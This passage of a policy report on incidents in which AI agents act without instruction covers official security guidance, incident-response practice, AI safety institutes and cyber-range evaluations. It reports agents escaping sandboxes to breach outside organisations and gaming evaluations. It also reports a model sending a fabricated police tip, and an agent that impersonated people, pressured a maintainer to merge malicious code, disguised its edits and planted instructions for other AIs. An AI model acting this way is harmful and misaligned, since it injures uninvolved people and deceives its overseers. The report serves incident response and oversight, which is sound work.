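Following the advice might not have prevented the incidents. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out through one software flaw and then, after the company responded, through another. The guide's recommendation of several overlapping layers of security is more useful here than its advice on any single control, because a second barrier at the edge of the network might have stopped the agents when the first failed.

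The advice on credentials would have helped more if it had been applied outside OpenAI, because a developer's agents can pick up someone else's credentials even when their own are perfectly managed. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and those credentials would not have worked if they had already expired.

Monitoring is the clearest match, but it is difficult during a hacking test. Monitoring tools detect unusual behaviour, and an agent that scans a network during such a test may be doing what its instructions require. An automatic pause would have stopped OpenAI's test after the alert in June, regardless of what the staff thought, but it would also have caused many needless interruptions. A better rule might be to pause only when an agent contacts an address outside the list of practice targets, since no exercise requires that.

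The guides are least helpful on how a developer and an outside evaluator should divide their work, but the operational technology guide recommends that organisations define the roles of the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. A similar agreement for a test would state who checks that the environment has no route to the internet, who watches the logs, who can stop the run and who contacts a victim. Irregular has been named in incidents involving several developers, so using one such agreement with every client might have prevented more than one incident.

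The May guide also recommends that developers probe agents for unexpected abilities and assess how well the agents can get past safeguards. These tests are much like the ones that went wrong. Testing is sensible because an untested agent is more dangerous to release, but the guide offers little on how secure the test environment must be when the agent is good at breaking out.

### Does the 2023 text cover a developer's own agent?

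The 2023 guidelines from the UK NCSC and its partners are mainly about protecting an AI system from people who attack it. The new threats they describe include corrupted training data, attempts to steal a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. The guidelines say providers should treat a security risk as critical when the compromise of a system could do serious damage. Testing for safety, as opposed to security, is "out of scope for these guidelines". The definition of a provider also fits poorly with a company testing a research model that it never intends to release.

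A few passages go further and say that developers assessing threats have to consider the effects on wider society and the possibility that a component behaves unexpectedly, even if nobody has attacked it. The limits on what an AI can do apply whatever the reason for its actions, and the access controls also cover research and development. A developer that followed these passages in 2023 would have had to consider what an agent might do to outsiders if it got out of its test environment.

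Many individual controls in the guidelines work against both outside attackers and a developer's own agents. A well-separated network, for example, keeps attackers out and agents in. But the later advice, on incidents and monitoring, focuses on the provider's own systems and customers, and the organisations that agents entered in 2026 were often neither part of the provider nor among its customers. The guidelines also tell providers to use the most secure settings by default, but have no advice for a company with a good reason to switch them off, as OpenAI had in its July test. They therefore cover a developer's own agent in a few sentences, but give the developer little help in applying them.

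Other official work made the same assumption. CISA held an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts. According to SecurityWeek, it focused on threats to the AI system, to other systems that the AI enables or creates, and to the information stored on them. That description does not cover an unrelated company's servers. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a May 2026 presentation by a computer scientist at the US standards agency NIST, still listed AI's roles in an incident as a victim or target, or as a deceiver that serves an attacker or a defender. An agent that breaks into a company without serving either does not clearly fit any of these roles.

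The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly departed from this view in their May guide. They warn that agents can hide their abilities, conceal flaws they discover and bypass instructions to reach a goal. Even so, a malicious person causes the harm in three of the guide's five main scenarios. In the scenario for behaviour risks, for example, an insider asks a software-update agent to delete the firewall logs as well. The section on "rogue agents" is about agents that someone has compromised. Agents that go rogue without being instructed to had no category of their own until US guidance on incident response added one in October 2026.

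### What legal force voluntary guidance has

None of these guides creates a legal duty, so no agency can fine a developer simply for ignoring them. According to CISA, the operational technology guide "does not create policies, impose requirements, mandate actions", and following it is voluntary. *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, likewise describes the 2023 guidelines as recommendations.

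Government contracts can make voluntary guidance mandatory. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 recommends controls for protecting sensitive government information, and the Department of Defense requires many of its contractors to apply them. In March 2025 one of these contractors, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had billed the government while falling short of its contracts' cyber security requirements. Federal contracts do not yet generally require companies to follow CISA's AI guides. GovWin IQ's *CISA’s Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT Points the Way* (2025), a market analysis for government suppliers, forecasts specific contract requirements and advises AI companies to prepare for them.

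Private customers can do the same, and the operational technology guide suggests terms for them to negotiate. A supplier would have to explain what AI its product contains, state where the models run, and let the customer switch AI features off. It should also tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can "take inappropriate action". If the contract includes that term, customers can sue a supplier that stays silent. The term protects only customers. Services Australia, for example, had no contract requiring OpenAI to tell it that an agent had entered the Medicare portal.

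Regulators can also use voluntary advice to decide whether a company's security was reasonable. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat poor cyber security as an unfair business practice. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that the company had lacked fair notice of what the law required, pointing among other things to a guidebook the FTC had published in 2007. The guidebook imposed no duties, but it could have helped Wyndham see that its security might be inadequate.

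California went further in 2016, when its Attorney General, Kamala Harris, wrote in a report on data breaches that a company lacked reasonable security if it had not adopted every relevant control on a voluntary list of 20. This was an enforcer's view rather than a court ruling, but companies had good reason to take notice.

In both examples, companies failed to protect their own customers' data, so the examples apply more directly to a breached organisation than to the agent's developer. To use its unfairness power against a developer, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, which could be difficult when an agent has mostly taken a company's code and passwords.

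California's SB 53 may make CISA's advice enforceable more directly. It requires large developers to have a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer that writes CISA's advice into its framework and then ignores it could be fined. The law does not say which standards a developer must choose, so a cautious company could avoid that risk by promising less in its framework.

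In a negligence claim, a victim can offer official guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A court does not have to accept either that guidance or industry practice as the standard. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time did not carry radios. A developer therefore could not defend itself simply by arguing that its competitors test their models in the same way.

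Following recognised guidance can also help a defendant. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law predates CISA's AI guides and does not name them, but a court outside Ohio might treat compliance with them as evidence of care.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could point out that the May guide had recommended human approval for outside connections ten weeks before the breach. OpenAI might reply that the guide is about adopting agents for everyday work, not testing a model's limits in a laboratory. That reply has some merit, but A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that the guide is also for organisations that design and develop agents. A better argument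 might be that the guide makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them, so failing to follow one is weak evidence of carelessness. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance of the 2023 guidelines, which it helped develop.

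## US guidance on responding to incidents that involve AI agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) released on 16 October 2026, advises developers on what to do when their own agents act without instructions. It contains ten voluntary practices and calls such an event an "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, which in official US usage now means AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

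The practices are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", a description that fits OpenAI's July test. The practices are therefore also meant for outside evaluators such as Irregular, which the state laws and the EU AI Act generally do not cover. They may also apply to deployers.

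### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" directed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures can be implicit, but they must serve to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes near misses as events that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

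A control incident originates from an AI system, whereas an ordinary cyber security incident targets a computer system or its information, and one event can be both. Control incidents include more than hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and it went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* This was probably a control incident, but it was not an autonomous AI cyber incident because sending a tip is not a break-in.

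Unlike most of the triggers in the state laws, the definition doesn't require damage, so the German wiki episode would qualify if the agents' actions were "significant". The operator has a good deal of discretion in deciding what counts as significant.

The reference to implicit policies helps the definition cover the intrusions by Anthropic's models, which had internet access by mistake. The agencies' examples also include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. The hardest case is the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The exercise is probably best read as implicitly limiting the model to the practice environment, though one could say that the model did what it was told. The definition does not depend on whether the model knew it had left that environment.

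The definition would also cause a problem if an "adversarial source" could be another of the operator's own agents. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face presumably joined in after reading what other agents had written, so most of that attack would fall outside the definition. The agencies are very unlikely to have meant this, since they wrote the guidance after a summer of such escapes.

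The agencies intentionally exclude prompt injection from control incidents. If an agent obeys text that an attacker planted, they treat the action as instructed, and they treat a model with a deliberately built-in backdoor the same way. The distinction makes sense because the remedies differ. A company defends against injection by controlling what its agent reads and trusts, while a control incident points to a problem with the agent or its limits. But some events will involve both. Suppose an attacker plants text telling an agent to copy one file, and the agent breaks into a second company to get it. The attacker directed the theft but perhaps not the break-in at the second company, which could be a separate control incident.

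### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit each agent's access; hold drills; open a channel for reports from outside; start a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors | Define what each agent may do; monitor the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
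| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Preserve models and logs; stop the affected agents and pause similar ones; revoke credentials they reached |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuild from verified copies; patch or report exploited flaws; test the controls; record who accepted the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Notify, share evidence and publish |

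The advice to pause similar agents would have mattered in July, when one group of agents shared its findings with hundreds of others. Stopping only the agent that triggered an alert would have left the rest running.

Under practice 7, the operator should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. This check alone might not have been enough to contain OpenAI's agents when the company resumed its cyber tests in July, because the agents used a different flaw the second time. The agencies also advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is more relevant to the OpenAI case.

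Recovery needs more care if the incident happened during training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An operator that simply resumes the run may reinforce the conduct that caused the incident. The agencies recommend recovery procedures that avoid this and do not make later misconduct harder to detect.

### Evidence, and what to do when the cause is unknown

Investigators need more evidence after an incident involving an AI agent than after an ordinary breach. The agencies recommend preserving the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, and sandbox and network logs, where the investigation needs them. Time-stamped, tamper-resistant records should allow investigators to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. The operator should also keep records of actions that the system rejected, because they show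 what the agent attempted.

An operator cannot count on recreating the incident later, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop in May. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and to cross-check them using models from outside the agent's family. METR had doubts about the AI agents that helped it analyse the July breach, which supports the advice on human verification.

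A complete log of an intrusion is risky to keep because it contains whatever the agent copied, including other people's passwords and personal data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile how they preserve evidence with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident happens.

If a company discovers that its agent has copied files from someone else's server, it may not know at first whether the agent acted on its own or followed instructions that an attacker had planted. The response in the first hours is much the same either way. The company still has to stop the agent, pause similar ones, preserve the evidence and tell the server's owner. Its legal duties to report also generally do not depend on which explanation is correct.

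The text the agent read will eventually settle whether the event was a control incident or an attack on the company. The company should save full copies of the web pages, files and messages that reached the agent before the intrusion, because an attacker can delete a planted page. If the logs show that the agent formed its plan before it read any hostile text, the event looks like a control incident. If the plan first appears in the planted text, the company was probably the victim of an attack.

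Until then, the sensible course is to treat the event as a possible control incident, report the cause as unknown, and correct the report later. Waiting to be certain of the cause would delay the warning to the victim, who needs to change passwords whatever the cause.

NIST's plans could make it harder to sort incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may add two parts to its main incident-response guide, Part A on cyber security incidents involving AI and Part B on misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions. These would sit alongside the separate practices for control incidents. A responder who has to choose among the three before knowing the cause would need a first page common to all of them.

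### Whom to notify, and when

- **Affected parties.** The operator should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those that were only a route to the final target. In July, that would have meant the services where the agents used exposed credentials as well as Hugging Face. The operator should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders.
- **Government.** The operator should first meet its legal duties, including any to report to CISA, and deal with law enforcement. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with two specialist bodies. One is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the other is the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should concentrate on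 the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them.
- **The public.** The operator should publish details where appropriate, "as early as feasible". National Law Review adds that an independent forensic audit is advisable.

The published summaries mention no deadline in hours or days for any of the voluntary notices. Reporting comes last in the list of stages, but the agencies intend operators to consult all the practices throughout an incident, so an operator should not wait for recovery before warning a victim. By contrast, The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

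The contents of a notice matter as well as its timing. In the Medicare case, a notice with a timeline, a transcript and a plain statement that OpenAI's agent had entered the portal would have been harder to mistake for a routine tip than the email OpenAI sent.

The agencies also want developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers to share lessons with one another. Irregular later said its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same problem in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. When one customer finds such a problem, only the evaluator knows which other customers used the same set-up.

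Lawyers may resist some of this sharing. The guidance does not address legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications with lawyers and some material prepared for litigation. A developer that hands over a transcript may be giving evidence to a company that is about to sue it. The developer could reduce this risk by sending the raw logs a victim needs and keeping its lawyers' analysis separate.

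### Does the guidance leave out the victims?

Ariel Parnes argues in TechRadar that the practices serve the laboratories and neglect the organisations their agents break into. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the guidance was not mainly written for them.

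Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and he recommends the kind of monitoring that security vendors sell. Even so, some of his points are good. The agencies tell operators to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", so a victim has to cancel its own credentials. The monitoring practice lists the model, its software, the host and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other companies' systems. Those companies keep their own records of how such accounts were used, which the agent normally does not write.

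He also warns that companies often keep logs for only 90 days, while Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins.

The guidance addresses part of the criticism. Parnes acknowledges that, under practice 8, laboratories should notify victims, and the advice to share transcripts would give a victim evidence it could not collect itself. A victim that can identify the laboratory should also be able to contact it first, through the channel for outside reports. But none of this gives victims any rights. Parnes suggests putting notification terms in contracts with AI suppliers, which would not have helped Services Australia or any other victim whose attacker was not one of its suppliers.

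It seems reasonable for guidance on running tests to address the people who run them. The stronger criticism is that a breached organisation has to piece together advice from other documents, most of which assume a hostile attacker.

### Sharing information with CISA

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. CISA can then compare reports and warn other likely targets. The playbook covers incidents in which AI is the victim or target, the role that Nelson links to its working definition. If an AI agent breaches a hospital, the hospital can still report the breach to CISA as an ordinary cyber incident, for example on the agency's online form.

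The playbook relies on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares technical signs of a threat, or measures against it, as the Act prescribes is protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The information is exempt from public-records requests, sharing it with the government does not waive privilege, and regulators face limits on using it for enforcement. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

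The Act that provides these protections lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that wants to share information in December 2026 should first check that Congress has renewed the Act again, because otherwise the company won't be protected. Information shared while the Act was in force remains protected.

The Act also may not protect all the sharing that the October practices request. To be protected from lawsuits, companies generally must send information to the government through the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, but the practices ask developers to share details with NIST and the NSA. An explanation of why an agent exceeded its limits also may not count as a sign of a cyber threat. A developer worried about liability could send the technical indicators through CISA and get legal advice about the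 rest.

### The alert on attackers' agents

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", tools such as ARTEX and PentAGI that use language models to automate stages of an intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not publish the number of incidents.

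Google's threat researchers agree with CISA that the frameworks increase attackers' speed and scale but don't change their techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. But the researchers also expect sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Because the techniques are the same, most of CISA's advice is familiar: patch quickly, require strong authentication, limit access and segment networks.

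Attacks that use familiar techniques can still succeed if they move faster than the organisation responds. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that an FBI alert of 13 November describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour". CISA therefore advises organisations to name in advance the people who may contain an attack, and to practise their response plans. Otherwise, a night-shift analyst may lose most of the available time looking for an executive before disconnecting a server.

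Scale also affects who becomes a target. Roth argues that skilled human attackers concentrated on valuable victims, but cheap agents can examine everyone's forgotten websites and old software. So the risk to a small organisation can rise considerably even if CISA is right that the techniques are unchanged.

MeriTalk reports that CISA recommends collecting logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform and ensuring staff can preserve forensic evidence quickly. The FBI's list of evidence, summarised in Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), includes sign-in and audit records from Microsoft's cloud services and "previously configured" activity data. An organisation cannot recover this activity data after an intrusion if it had not already switched on recording.

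Victims also need good records to determine whom they have to notify. The Vanguard USA says intruders who attacked customers of ConnectWise, an IT company, gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, but Legal 500 describes attempted sign-ins. The difference matters to the account holders, and only the sign-in logs can show which attempts succeeded.

CISA wrote the alert about human attackers, but a breached organisation can follow the same steps when nobody directed the agent.

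## What AI safety institutes can do before and after an incident

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Before an incident, it can measure how well a model hacks and look for signs that it will attack targets nobody told it to attack. After an incident, the four institutes compared below depend on voluntary cooperation, because they cannot order a developer to hand over its logs and no law requires anyone to report an incident to them. The UK's institute had an incident of its own during a routine test in July 2026.

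### Four institutes and one regulator

| | US (CAISSI) | UK (UK AISI) | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan | No statute; part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute; part of the industry department | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five US developers | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation |
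| Power to compel | None | None | None, though a planned law may change this | None of its own; the science ministry has some |
| Duty to report incidents to it | None; US guidance invites voluntary reports | None | None | None |
| Link to the national cyber agency | Works with CISA's parent department; wrote guidance with CISA and the NSA | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviews its tests and issues warnings based on them | Learned of the Medicare breach four days after the cyber agency did | The ministry behind the institute also oversees KISA, the internet security agency |

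South Korea's institute is the only one of the four with a basis in statute. The AI Basic Act allows the science ministry to run the institute and lists its tasks, mainly research, evaluation methods and international cooperation. The Act also requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks, but they send the results to the ministry.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the US institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when official usage switched to "super intelligence".

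Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main government contact for testing AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking, and checks foreign models for hidden backdoors. The mandate also includes representing the US abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, but not investigating incidents.

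CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI's partners since 2024, had renegotiated theirs. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

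The centre is small. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research on how safely models perform, and members of Congress started asking why in August. It still issues guidance, including the October practices on control incidents.

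The centre's independence is also in question. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. According to the Associated Press, staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre publishes so little that outsiders will find it hard to tell which side is right.

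The administration has also disclosed little about its separate framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the measures it uses or a start date. CNA says that CAISSI has a role in the framework.

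The European Commission's AI Office does some of the same work as AI safety institutes, but it is a regulator, so developers cannot lawfully refuse its demands for documents the way they can refuse an institute's. One argument for keeping testing separate from regulation is that developers may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off if the tester cannot punish them for what it finds. But if access is voluntary, a developer can withdraw it after an incident, when it is most useful.

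Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn questioned, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing plays if developers hire outside evaluators. One answer is that an institute does not depend on the developer for its income and can compare results across rival developers. A developer can limit what a hired firm sees or stop using it, though it can also refuse to work with an institute.

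### What the international network does

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members test the same models, compare their methods and try to agree on good practice, so that each country can use the others' results. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats. Members met in Seoul this year, according to a July post by UK AISI.

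Institutes also cooperate in pairs. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed to share research findings and evaluation practices with the Australian institute. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

The network does not license models, and developers do not report incidents to it. If Australia followed its parliamentary committee's suggestion and relied on the network for models trained abroad, members would have to vouch for a particular company's model to a foreign regulator, which would be a new role for the network. The US centre might be reluctant to do this because it has been instructed to guard against burdensome foreign rules.

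### How a cyber evaluation works

Institutes often evaluate a model before its release, and the public may get a different version. When UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report.

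The testers then run the model without its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This lets them measure the most the model can do, since a refusal would not show whether it could have done the task. The result is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards than of what an ordinary customer can do.

UK AISI tests models with two kinds of task. The first is a set of 95 short exercises at four levels of difficulty, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a website. On the expert-level exercises, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent on average and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network where the agent must carry out a whole attack. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion because an agent that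 is good at each step may still lose track of its plan or get stuck halfway.

The Last Ones, a cyber range, simulates an intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network. A model must complete all 32 steps to succeed. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. By May, a newer version of Mythos had succeeded in 6 of 10, a figure repeated in Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The newer version may be a real improvement, but with ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck.

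UK AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The agent had no login details, and its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research network.

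GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model involved in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time, and the difference is too large to be due to luck. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

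UK AISI attached a long list of limits to this result:

- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or other defender responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most companies now do.
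- A configuration error let the agents reach internal systems from the start, without first breaking in from outside.

The last of these changed what the test measured, because an attacker normally has to get into a network before moving through it, and the agents skipped most of the work of getting in. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

Other limits may make the test understate the risk. The institute regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the results are of little use for judging operations like GTG-1002, where people and an agent worked together.

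### What a result can change

The most direct use of an institute's results is to warn defenders. On the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to reassess their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. The NCSC also said cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

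Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also acknowledged none of his advice was new. An institute can tell defenders how urgent familiar security work has become, but it will not often give them a new defence.

Repeated tests can also reveal a trend. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that it was doubling faster. Organisations that plan their security budgets a year ahead may find the trend more useful than any single score.

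An institute's findings can inform a developer's decision to release a model, but they cannot block the release. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale about two weeks before UK AISI published its findings on the model, though the institute may have shared them with OpenAI earlier. OpenAI says customers need extra vetting to use the model's riskier cyber abilities. The prime minister saw the findings before publication, so ministers had the information even though the institute had no power to act on it.

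Tests can lead to repairs too. In July 2025, CAISI's experts found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a browser and other tools for its customers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws looked harmless at first because of other protections. The experts then combined them with a trick that misled the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

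Institutes also test the barriers around a model, which often failed in 2026. In March, UK AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their test environments, and in July it described its attempts to defeat the monitoring tools that developers use internally. Testing OpenAI's research network in these ways before the summer might have been more useful than measuring its models' hacking skill again.

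Published results may also matter in law. California argues that the Hugging Face breach was "entirely foreseeable". A developer that has received a government finding about the same behaviour in its model will struggle to claim that a later incident was unforeseeable. The state laws also lack a baseline for judging whether catastrophic risk has increased. Institutes' results for earlier models could supply one, though nobody has yet used them this way in a reported case.

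### The test that became an incident

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. The test compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

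Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, tried to plant instructions for other AI systems, and left public messages that later agents found and used.

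UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake was not the only cause, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

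UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and only because people were vigilant. It contained the incident within about an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because the institute relied on general network monitoring and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

UK AISI had reason to be more careful. On 21 July, four days before the agents' first unsanctioned action, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating in an exercise is much less serious than attacking strangers, and the institute says open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

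It has since promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. The agents in those tests also benefited from a configuration error, but this one could not affect anyone outside.

### Who was told, and which rules bind a government tester

UK AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its account, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an independent review by METR. It did not say when it first contacted GitHub, and in its summary it listed no regulator or police force among those it informed.

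Almost none of the reporting duties for developers apply to a body like this:

| Rule | Does it bind UK AISI? |
|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No; they cover companies that train frontier models |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No; it covers providers of models |
| UK data protection law | Yes, but it requires a report only if a security failure affects personal data the institute holds |
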